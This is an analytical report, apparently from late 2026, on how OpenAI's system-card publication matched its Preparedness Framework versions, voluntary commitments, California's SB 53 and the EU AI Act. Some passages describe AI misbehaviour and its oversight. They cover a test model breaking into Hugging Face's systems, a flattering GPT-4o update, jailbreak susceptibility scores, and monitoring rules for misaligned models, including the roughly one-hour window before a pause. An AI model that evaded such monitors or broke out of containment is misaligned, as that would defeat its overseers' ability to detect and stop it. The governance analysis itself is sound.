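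OpenAI's record soon worsened. On 6 June 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini that it had deployed less than a week before to change the length of the model's answers. Its monitoring had detected more answers with problematic content. The release notes have an entry for the withdrawal but none for the deployment. OpenAI may have announced the deployment somewhere else, but a user who relied on the notes would have learned of the new version only when OpenAI was withdrawing it.

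### Who decides what counts as frontier

OpenAI's case for GPT-4.1 depended on the word "frontier", which had already caused the company difficulty in February. The launch-day copy of the GPT-4.5 card confirms what the press reported at the time. In the section on the Preparedness tests, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" but was its largest language model. OpenAI deleted the line hours later, "for reasons unclear", according to *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025).

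OpenAI's reason for the original sentence was that GPT-4.5 introduced no new frontier abilities compared with its reasoning models, and did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the Preparedness tests. The researcher Nathan Lambert disagreed with the label in his newsletter, Interconnects, because GPT-4.5 was the biggest model the general public had been able to try. He concluded that it was a frontier model whose release just wasn't very exciting.

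Both sides had a point, since they were measuring different things. OpenAI used at least three tests over two years. After researchers raised concerns about GPT-4.1, CyberScoop, a computer security news site, asked OpenAI about its policy. A spokesperson referred it to the scope clause in the new Preparedness Framework and to a 2023 post on governance. CyberScoop quotes the post as giving priority to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

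| Test for a frontier model | Who used it | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful overall than any company's existing models | OpenAI, 2023 | No | No |
| New abilities compared with OpenAI's reasoning models | OpenAI, February 2025 | No | Arguably, in coding |
| More intelligent than o3, or usable in a new way | Heidecke, May 2025 | No | No |
| Larger than earlier public models | Lambert, February 2025 | Yes | Unknown |

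The 2023 test wouldn't have required system cards for o3-mini or GPT-4.5 either, but OpenAI published both. The GPT-4.5 card is particularly hard to reconcile with the company's position on GPT-4.1. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" in that card in February, and less than seven weeks later it gave the same description of GPT-4.1 as its reason for not writing one.

Under a relative test, a model can also go unreported even though it is more capable than an earlier one that got a card. GPT-4 got a card of about sixty pages in 2023 because it was the most capable model at the time. GPT-4.1 was better at everything than GPT-4o, GPT-4's successor, but it got no card because other models had overtaken it by 2025. As long as the best models keep improving, abilities that once called for months of outside testing can appear in a new model with no report, and a company that fell behind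 its rivals would never have to report anything.

There is still a decent argument for a relative test. If people can already use a stronger model, a weaker one shouldn't give them much new help with something like building a biological weapon. It also makes sense for a company with a limited number of testers to assign them to the model that might be the first to reach a dangerous level of capability. For the most severe risks, this argument seems right but incomplete.

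But it relies on the weaker model being at least as well protected, and the GPT-4.5 card contains evidence against that. OpenAI ran a public jailbreak test called StrongReject, which tries many techniques on each harmful request. The score measures how safely a model responds to the most effective tenth of them, with 1 as the best result. The o1 model scored 0.87, GPT-4o 0.37 and GPT-4.5 0.34. GPT-4.5 was less capable than o1 at most dangerous tasks but far easier to jailbreak. OpenAI rated it medium for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and for persuasion, on a scale where anything above medium would have blocked the release.

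Other harms hardly depend on whether a model is at the frontier. The flattering GPT-4o was an update to a model almost a year old, and it was dangerous because of how it behaved towards users and how many people used it. A critic quoted by CyberScoop expected businesses to use GPT-4.1 widely. A cheap, fast model that thousands of companies build into their products can do more everyday damage than a more capable model that few people can afford.

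A model can matter for risk without being the most capable. The frontier label is useful for deciding how much testing to do, but much less so for deciding whether to publish the results. OpenAI could have answered most of the criticism over GPT-4.1 by publishing a few pages with the standard scores and, if it had skipped the severe-risk tests, a sentence explaining why.

### The count

| Year | Launches | On time | Late | No card |
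|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, from GPT-4 | 2 | 1 (50%) | 0 | 1 (50%) |
| 2024 | 3 | 2 (67%) | 1 (33%) | 0 |
| 2025, to GPT-5 | 9 | 7 (78%) | 1 (11%) | 1 (11%) |
| Total | 14 | 10 (71%) | 2 (14%) | 2 (14%) |

The share on time rises each year, but there are so few launches that one can change the result. If the Bing chatbot counts as the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI published nothing on time in 2023. The choice of which launches to count matters even more. Adding GPT-4o mini, o3-pro and the five major GPT-4o updates would bring the total to 21, fewer than half of which had their own card on time.

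OpenAI seems to have been reliable about publishing system cards on time for launches it considered important, and unreliable for the rest. Every model it presented as a step forward in reasoning, from o1-preview to GPT-5, had a card on the first day. The major exception among the big launches was GPT-4o, which had no card on its first day.

After GPT-5, OpenAI often extended an existing card instead of writing a new one, as it did for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This makes the lag harder to measure, because the address and title may belong to the older model and only the addendum has the right date. The lag is easier to measure for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI released the model, its system card and the safety overview on the same day, 3 September 2026.

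Small updates remained poorly documented into 2026. The release notes for GPT-5.2 Instant in February, GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May describe a better tone and clearer answers but give no safety results. On 4 February OpenAI disclosed that it had shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on 10 January, and that it had also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, an error that lasted 25 days.

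By the autumn this had begun to change. A copy of OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page from late November 2026 lists an addendum for an update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October and an entry for that month's updates to GPT-6 Sol and Luna. In 2025 OpenAI would probably have given such updates only a paragraph in the release notes. In July OpenAI had also published the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) for its new voice models. The page also lists a card for an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material, which is a narrow tool and not a frontier model.

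## Comparing the versions of the Preparedness Framework

The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dates from 18 December 2023 and was in force for every launch from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. OpenAI replaced it with version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025, the day after launching GPT-4.1 without a system card. OpenAI published the first system card under version 2, for o3, on 16 April.

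Both versions deal only with severe harm, which version 2 defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither requires any technical disclosure, so a company could follow either version fully and still score 0 on the first four items of the checklist.

| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
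| Levels | Low, Medium, High and Critical, each before and after safeguards | High and Critical, before safeguards |
| Models covered | No stated exceptions | Deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a level whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses |
| Time of testing | Before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before deployment, and during development if forecasts justify it |
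| Bar to release | A rating above Medium after safeguards | A High rating, until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Bar to further development | A Critical rating after safeguards | A Critical rating, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Final decision | OpenAI's leadership, which the board can overrule | The same |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the test results | Outside tests where OpenAI finds them warranted and feasible |
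| Publication | A scorecard, with no promise for each release | Results for "major deployments", with redactions |

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same result with half the operations, a training run of the same size has twice the effective compute.

OpenAI also redefined the levels. Under the beta, a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Under version 2, it only has to do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to reach. OpenAI used the newer wording when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026. Both versions also count a model as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. Unless Astra met that definition, it might have stayed at High under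 the beta.

Version 2 made the Critical level harder to reach in biology. The beta rated a model Critical if it would help anyone, even someone without training, to create a known biological weapon. Version 2 drops that criterion, so the same model could now be rated High. But version 2 measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so a new model can't appear harmless merely because models from the previous year were nearly as helpful.

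Under model autonomy, the beta also rated a model Critical if it could survive and copy itself on the internet with minimal instruction. From that category, Version 2 tracks only AI self-improvement. It rates a model Critical if, for example, the model lets OpenAI repeat progress like that from o1 to o3 in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. Self-replication became a "research category", which OpenAI studies without setting a level that would stop development.

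A rating from before April 2025 is therefore not on the same scale as a later one, even where the word is the same.

The decision-makers barely changed. In both versions, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff makes recommendations and the leadership decides, with or without consulting the group. But in the beta, the leadership was to appoint the group's members in consultation with the board, and a dedicated Preparedness team was to send the group, the leadership and the board a monthly report. Version 2 omits the consultation and the monthly report, and doesn't mention the team by name. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remained. Under the beta, disbanding the team would have left nobody to do much of the required work, but the dispute was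 hard for outsiders to judge because Version 2 assigns the team no specific duties.

### What OpenAI promised to publish

In the beta, OpenAI did not promise to publish results for each release. The closest provision was the Scorecard, one of the document's three parts, which OpenAI intended to update frequently and use to "indicate our current assessments" of the risk in each category. OpenAI published only a template with invented ratings and an X or Y in place of each percentage, although readers could reasonably expect a completed Scorecard because it was part of a public document. The only clause on who could see OpenAI's reports and decisions gave access to the board and to people within OpenAI.

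From GPT-4o on, OpenAI printed its ratings in system cards, and version 2 turned this habit into a written promise. For major deployments, OpenAI will publish:

- the scope of the testing
- capability results for each tracked category
- its reasons for deploying the model
- any other facts about the model's development or abilities that were decisive.

If a model is above the High threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards.

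The later version of the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to disclosing more than the beta did. OpenAI now promises to publish its reasons for a release, which it had not promised in the beta. This addition is especially useful because readers can check the reasons against the results.

But the promise doesn't define a major deployment or set a deadline, so a system card published 87 days after the model, as GPT-4o's was, would satisfy it. OpenAI may also redact or summarize the results "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". "Such as" allows for other reasons, and nothing obliges OpenAI to mark what it has removed. In 2023, OpenAI cited competition as a reason for withholding how it built GPT-4, and under version 2 it can cite a commercial reason for withholding risk results too.

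OpenAI also gave up the Scorecard, which was supposed to track the company's current level of risk whether or not a release was coming. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced version 2, explains that the Capabilities Report replaced it. Staff submit this report to the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI promises to publish information about the results but not the report itself. A model still in testing hasn't been deployed, so the public may learn nothing about it. The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was still in testing.

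The post also words the promise differently, saying OpenAI will continue to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", as it had for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. "With" implies publication at launch, though OpenAI had published two of those six system cards late. The list also includes GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had said was not a frontier model, so by the same standard OpenAI should have published findings for GPT-4.1.

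### Persuasion and the lower levels

OpenAI wrote that it removed persuasion from the framework because the risks don't fit its definition of severe harm and many of them need society-wide solutions. It said it would instead rely on its Model Spec (its public guidelines for model behavior), restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

In the beta, OpenAI wrote that a model with High persuasion could "dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes", and called a Critical one a weapon for controlling nation-states. A stolen election may kill nobody and cause no damage measurable in dollars, so it can fall outside version 2's definition of severe harm, however serious it is. OpenAI could have added a third kind of harm to that definition.

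The ban on campaigning forbids certain uses, and the Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Neither replacement measures how persuasive a model is or sets a level that would stop its release. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and respect for human agency. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text.

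The difficulty of measuring persuasion is a stronger argument for the change. The beta defined its High level as the persuasive power of a "country-wide change agent", and it's hard to imagine how a company could test for that before a launch. But that is a reason to write a better threshold, and OpenAI could have kept publishing persuasion results without any threshold.

OpenAI wrote that it dropped Low and Medium because those levels "were not operationally involved" in its work under the framework. This is puzzling, since Medium had been the highest rating at which it could deploy a model. OpenAI probably meant that only a rise to High led to any action, and in that sense two levels are enough.

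Under version 2, however, readers of system cards learn less about risks below the High threshold. Deep research received four medium ratings and GPT-4.5 received two low ones, but both would now be classed only as below High. OpenAI had argued in the beta that "monitoring gradations of risk will enable us to get in front of escalating threats". Outsiders can still follow the trend through test scores, but they no longer get OpenAI's judgment of what the scores mean until a model reaches High.

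Version 2 improved the framework by dropping the ratings after safeguards. OpenAI had planned to produce these ratings by rerunning the same tests on the model with its safeguards on. A model that refuses every question about viruses scores near zero on such tests, so it looks safe even if a jailbreak would get it to answer. In version 2, OpenAI calls this approach flawed. It now tests a helpful-only version to find out what the model can do, and evaluates each safeguard separately.

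### Derived models and safety drills

A footnote in version 2 covers models that OpenAI makes from an earlier one by fine-tuning, distillation or quantization (storing the weights less precisely so the model needs fewer computing resources to run). If the earlier model was below High, the new one will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly.

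OpenAI doesn't justify the footnote separately, but elsewhere in the document it explains that it now releases models more often and needs methods that keep up. The exemption is sensible for a quantized copy, which is usually slightly worse than the original.

Skipping tests is harder to justify for fine-tuned models, because much of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 seems to have come from training after pre-training, and "fine-tune" could cover a good deal of that. OpenAI may also need to run tests to find out whether a model has improved enough to need testing. Small changes can also add up. Five updates that each raise a model's score by 15% double it (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01), although no single update looks significant. The beta partly addressed this with its rule about effective compute and its promise to test often enough to catch "any non-trivial capability change".

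The beta called for a safety drill at least once a year, to practise the company's response to a fast-moving emergency and see how it held up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". OpenAI later wrote that it was shifting its attention from drills to continuous red teaming of its safeguards. Red teaming tests whether a safeguard works, but it does not test, as a drill does, whether the people in charge will stop a profitable project at short notice.

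The Hugging Face incident was the kind of emergency that OpenAI had in mind in 2023. A drill might not have helped, because OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model at all. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Drills would be useful for practicing a rule OpenAI has set since then, that staff should pause suspicious activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

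### If a rival releases a risky model

Version 2 allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust its own requirements if it meets three conditions:

1. It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
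2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that safeguards on one model achieve less once an equally dangerous model is available without them. Someone who wants help with a weapon would use the other model, and OpenAI's restrictions would mostly inconvenience honest researchers.

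OpenAI says the third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. But the condition sets a low floor, since a company can do slightly better than a reckless competitor and still do badly. If every company adopted the same clause, each could lower its standards towards those of the least careful. The first condition is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met, and the extra risk from its own model will tend to look small once a dangerous model from another company is already in circulation. That risk may not be small, because far more people use ChatGPT than an obscure rival.

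The requirement to announce the change is the best part of the clause, but there is a way around it. Elsewhere, version 2 lists the evidence that the Safety Advisory Group uses to decide whether safeguards are sufficient for any deployment. One item is the "baseline risk from other deployments", including those of other companies. A rival's release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary review, without anyone treating this as an adjustment that must be announced. OpenAI may not intend this, but the text doesn't rule it out.

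### Internal use and misalignment

The beta devoted one sentence to the possibility that a model might act against its developers' wishes. OpenAI would need dependable evidence that a model at the Critical level wouldn't start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to before continuing with it. Version 2 has a section of safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues harmful aims of its own. These include monitoring the model's actions, keeping logs that it can't edit and limiting its access to the internet.

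In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a first reaction to version 2, Stein-Perlman called the new version's attention to misalignment during internal use much better than the "extremely frustrating" sentence in the beta. He also found its structure more sensible and its account of how tests and safeguards fit together clearer. Version 2 keeps the beta's separate thresholds for deploying a model and for training it further, which thezvi had liked in his review of the beta, *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*.

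Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The text supports this. OpenAI promises to set a target for how well each safeguard should work but gives no targets, and it describes its tables of safeguards as illustrative. Two companies could both claim to have "sufficiently minimized" a risk even if one accepted ten times as much risk as the other.

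He was also moderately worried about the thresholds, above all in cybersecurity. The High threshold there matters for misalignment too, because High in cybersecurity is the only rating whose own guidelines call for safeguards against a misaligned model, and they do so only for large-scale internal use. A model that reaches High in AI self-improvement needs only better security, such as tighter control over who can access it. Yet under the research category of long-range autonomy, another table lists a "misalignment" safeguards report as a potential response for any model at High or Critical. The two tables are hard to reconcile, and OpenAI doesn't say which takes precedence.

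### What the change log leaves out

Version 2 ends its main text with a log of twelve key changes. It openly lists the contested ones, including the removal of persuasion, the end of the Low and Medium levels, the lower priority for drills and the rival-release clause. But the log omits several other changes or mentions them only vaguely.

| Subject | Change from the beta | In the log |
|---|---|---|
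| Audits | Independent audits of test results became outside tests at OpenAI's discretion | No |
| Monthly reports | Removed | No |
| Doubling of effective compute | No longer triggers tests | No |
| Fine-tuning for misuse | OpenAI promised to test models specially trained for a harmful task; version 2 mentions such training only as an example, for models whose weights it will release | Only as "more detail" on testing |
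| Derived models | New exemption | No |
| Board's say in choosing the advisory group | Removed | No |
| Critical level in cybersecurity | "All software projects" became "many" critical systems | No |
| Critical level in biology | No longer covers help for untrained people with known threats | No |
| Publication | New promise for major deployments | No |

The change to fine-tuning could affect test results considerably. Testing a helpful-only model measures the capabilities it already has, while further training on laboratory protocols might improve its answers to laboratory questions. Some customers can fine-tune OpenAI's models through the API, and anyone who stole the weights could use or retrain them without restriction. OpenAI can reasonably say that other outsiders can't retrain a model whose weights they don't have.

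For readers of system cards, the most important omission from version 2 may be the audits of capability tests. In the beta, OpenAI wrote that qualified third parties would audit the tests "to ensure accurate reporting of results", by repeating them or by reviewing the method. The beta let OpenAI decide how often to hold the audits, which weakened the promise. Version 2 keeps independent audits only for security controls. An outside group that runs its own tests, as SecureBio and METR did for GPT-5, provides useful evidence about the model but doesn't check whether OpenAI reported its own numbers correctly.

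Most of the changes that OpenAI left out of its log weakened the framework. But it also left out the new publication promise, which it had every reason to advertise, and a definition of Critical that is easier to meet, both of which strengthened the framework. This looks more like a log written hastily or at a high level than an attempt to hide bad news.

### GPT-4.1 under the coverage test

Version 2 covers a launch or update if the model could plausibly reach High or Critical capability and no existing safeguards report addresses the risks. It gives four examples of such deployments.

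| Example in version 2 | How GPT-4.1 compares | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier model for external release | OpenAI said it wasn't one | Disputed |
| An agentic system that substantially advances the frontier | A model on its own, though OpenAI recommended it for agents | Probably not |
| A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model | A new model, which can read far longer texts than GPT-4o | Probably not |
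| An incremental update with an unexpectedly significant gain in ability | 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, against 33.2% for GPT-4o | Unclear |

The last example depends on the word "unexpectedly". A gain of 21 percentage points is large, but OpenAI had set out to build a better model for programmers and may have forecast the result almost exactly. Outsiders would need to see the forecast to apply the test. An expected gain can also be dangerous, so it's strange that surprise matters at all.

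Since these are only examples, the general test should settle the matter. By the time OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, it had almost certainly finished testing o3, which it rated below High in every category. o3 was better even at coding, which was GPT-4.1's strongest area and is relevant to both cybersecurity and self-improvement. GPT-4.1 therefore had little chance of reaching High, and OpenAI could reasonably leave it out under version 2. If the case was unclear, the Safety Advisory Group would decide, and it wouldn't have to publish its decision.

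However, the beta was still in force when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April, and a model needed a rating to meet the beta's limit of Medium. GPT-4.1's 21-point gain in coding over GPT-4o was hardly trivial, which weakens any argument that it could inherit GPT-4o's rating. The beta is better read as requiring OpenAI to test GPT-4.1 but not to publish the results.

The scope clause that OpenAI's spokesperson later cited to CyberScoop therefore came too late to justify the launch. It is also the weaker rule for a case like this one, because under it OpenAI would have no duty to test GPT-4.1 and so no results to publish, even if adding the model to ChatGPT a month later counted as a major deployment.

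### The rewrite announced in 2026

In version 2, OpenAI committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, so the first review was due by 15 April 2026. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced the outcome of a review, and the clause doesn't require it to. On 28 May, in a post introducing a separate document on new legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. It may have reviewed the text that spring and decided not to change it.

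On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI promised to develop the framework further and said it intended to involve outside organizations.

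The press described this as a rewrite. The Next Web and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* both reported that most of the document dated from 2023, which is misleading because OpenAI had replaced the coverage test, the levels and most of the safeguards in 2025. The governance structure and parts of the Critical definitions do go back to the beta.

The incident exposed a gap between training and deployment. Version 2 requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity, but it isn't clear that a test run counts as deployment. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and hadn't applied it to every run where a model could use tools.

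The new rules in the August post are more specific than anything in version 2. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a problem. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they should pause the work. A model could therefore keep running for about an hour after the problem surfaces, even if everyone met the targets. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute that it covers, so The Next Web exaggerated slightly when it called this "a fifth of the machine".

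In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, though it did not promise to. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, in a post that still linked to the April 2025 framework. Version 2 also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused a significant number of Astra workloads while others continued under the new controls. Whether OpenAI complied depends on whether a standard announced in a blog post counts as specified. OpenAI can fairly argue that it does, since version 2 does not specify where the standard must appear.

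On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write a structured argument, with evidence, that a training run is safe before they continue it. OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes safety reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment.

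OpenAI seems not to have published a version 3 by the end of November 2026, more than nineteen months after version 2. The beta had lasted sixteen months. Anyone who wants to know OpenAI's current rules has to combine version 2 with these posts, and they aren't always consistent. For example, version 2 makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for reviewing every deployment within the framework's scope, but OpenAI wrote in November that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. That could be loose wording or a real change in who checks a release, and there is no new change log to clarify which.

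## Checking publication against promises and laws

A late or missing system card breaks a promise or law only if that promise or law required OpenAI to publish one. That depends on which models it covers, when it took effect and whether it sets a deadline. Most disputes over whether OpenAI complied have been about which models were covered.

### The voluntary promises

On 21 July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies made eight commitments at the White House. One was to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", including the safety tests, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. This commitment covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to that limit after GPT-4.1 came out without a system card.

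The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which OpenAI signed in Seoul on 21 May 2024, are a little broader. They cover general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model that only equals its best rivals is included. Signatories promised to report publicly on what their models can and can't do, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to be open about how they applied the framework, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, which each company judges for itself.

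Neither set of commitments sets a deadline for reporting on a particular model, so a company could publish a report three months after launch and still meet its commitments.

OpenAI ranked first in the main study of the White House promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments to assess what 16 companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored 83%, while the average was just over half. But the score combines reporting with matters such as security and the labelling of AI-generated content, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI reported on every model it should have. It is also much higher than OpenAI's 35 out of 100 in the 2025 transparency index, partly because the companies promised the White House very little technical disclosure.

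A harsher study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and no framework scored above 35%. SaferAI graded the quality of the documents, so a low score doesn't mean that a company failed to follow its framework.

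### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, such as OpenAI.

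Such a developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it deals with catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A substantially modified model needs a report too. The report covers the model's intended uses, the results of the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all this information.

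Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the public records law, so the public can't get them through a records request. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymized yearly summary.

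The definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that a model could do a lot of damage to other people's computers without its developer having to report it. If a company loses control of a model and nobody is hurt, the incident counts only in special cases, such as when the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Act is stricter about redactions than OpenAI's own rules. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from a published document, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could cut material without telling readers.

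The Act's main weakness is that each company writes the framework it has to follow, and a vague framework is hard to break. No one routinely checks compliance either, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complains, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly. The maximum penalty, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company valued at $852 billion.

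### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply. The Act has two sets of duties that are easy to confuse.

One set of rules applies to nearly all general-purpose models and concerns how the company built them. The company must write technical documentation that includes the architecture, the number of parameters, the training method, the training compute and the energy used. This covers almost everything that OpenAI withheld for GPT-4. The company must give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request, but the public has no right to see it.

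The public gets a summary of the training data on an official template. Companies must name the large public datasets they used and the websites from which they took the most text, but they can give the total amount in very broad ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens for text. They don't have to list individual works, so a novelist probably couldn't find her book in the summary, though a newspaper could often find its website.

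The other set of duties concerns severe risks and applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under the Code, the company sends the AI Office a full Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time it launches the model in the EU. It publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, a condition that leaves much open to dispute.

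GPT-5 came out five days after the rules took effect, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI owed a data summary at launch or has until August 2027. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a company does to a model after its main pre-training run as part of the same model. If GPT-5 shares a pre-training run with a model that was already on the market, OpenAI could argue that the later deadline applies. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether GPT-5 shares one.

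### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its 20-page *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The document is OpenAI's official framework under the California Act and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code.

OpenAI's most useful promise is to publish details of its risk assessments "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches", because it sets a deadline and the Preparedness Framework does not. But the promise doesn't require a system card, since "other reporting" could mean a launch post or a web page. "Details" could also mean a few selected results.

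OpenAI also leaves unclear how much of the underlying report the public will see. It says that it records its assessments in a Model Report, and that this is the transparency report California refers to. The transparency report is public in California, while the full Model Report goes to the AI Office in the EU. OpenAI presumably intends to publish one version and send the AI Office a longer one, but it doesn't explain this in the document.

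For its most capable models, OpenAI will decide every six months whether the Model Report needs an update. It won't consider one necessary if:

- the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update
- it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

OpenAI releases models so often that the second exception could apply much of the time. An old model with an outdated report may stay in use long after its successor comes out. The check also might not have caught the overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days. For such updates, the framework says only that OpenAI "may" run lighter tests.

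The law requires OpenAI to publish a log of material changes to the framework, with its reasons for them, within 30 days. The log in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework left out several important changes, and a similar omission from the required log could break the law.

The new framework also covers "harmful manipulation", including interference in elections, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. The EU Code requires companies to consider this risk. But OpenAI sets no risk levels for it, calls its approach "exploratory" and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release, so it will probably publish few new test results.

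OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for its own rules, which are sometimes stricter. The new framework defines "Tier 3" cyber ability in nearly the same words that version 2 of the Preparedness Framework uses for the Critical level, but it leaves out the promise to halt development of such a model. Under the new framework, a model "may be approved for continued development" if OpenAI decides that its remaining risk is acceptable.

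### Which framework applied before May 2026

The California Act had been in force for almost five months by then, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have said publicly which document was its official framework during that time. The Preparedness Framework is the only plausible candidate. If it wasn't the one, OpenAI had apparently failed to publish a framework.

Anthropic avoided this uncertainty by announcing a separate compliance framework before the Act took effect and saying that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI made a similar separation only in May, so its promises may have been legally binding in February and voluntary by July.

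### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that the release broke California's new AI safety law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that the law obliges OpenAI to follow its Preparedness Framework, that the framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model at this level, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

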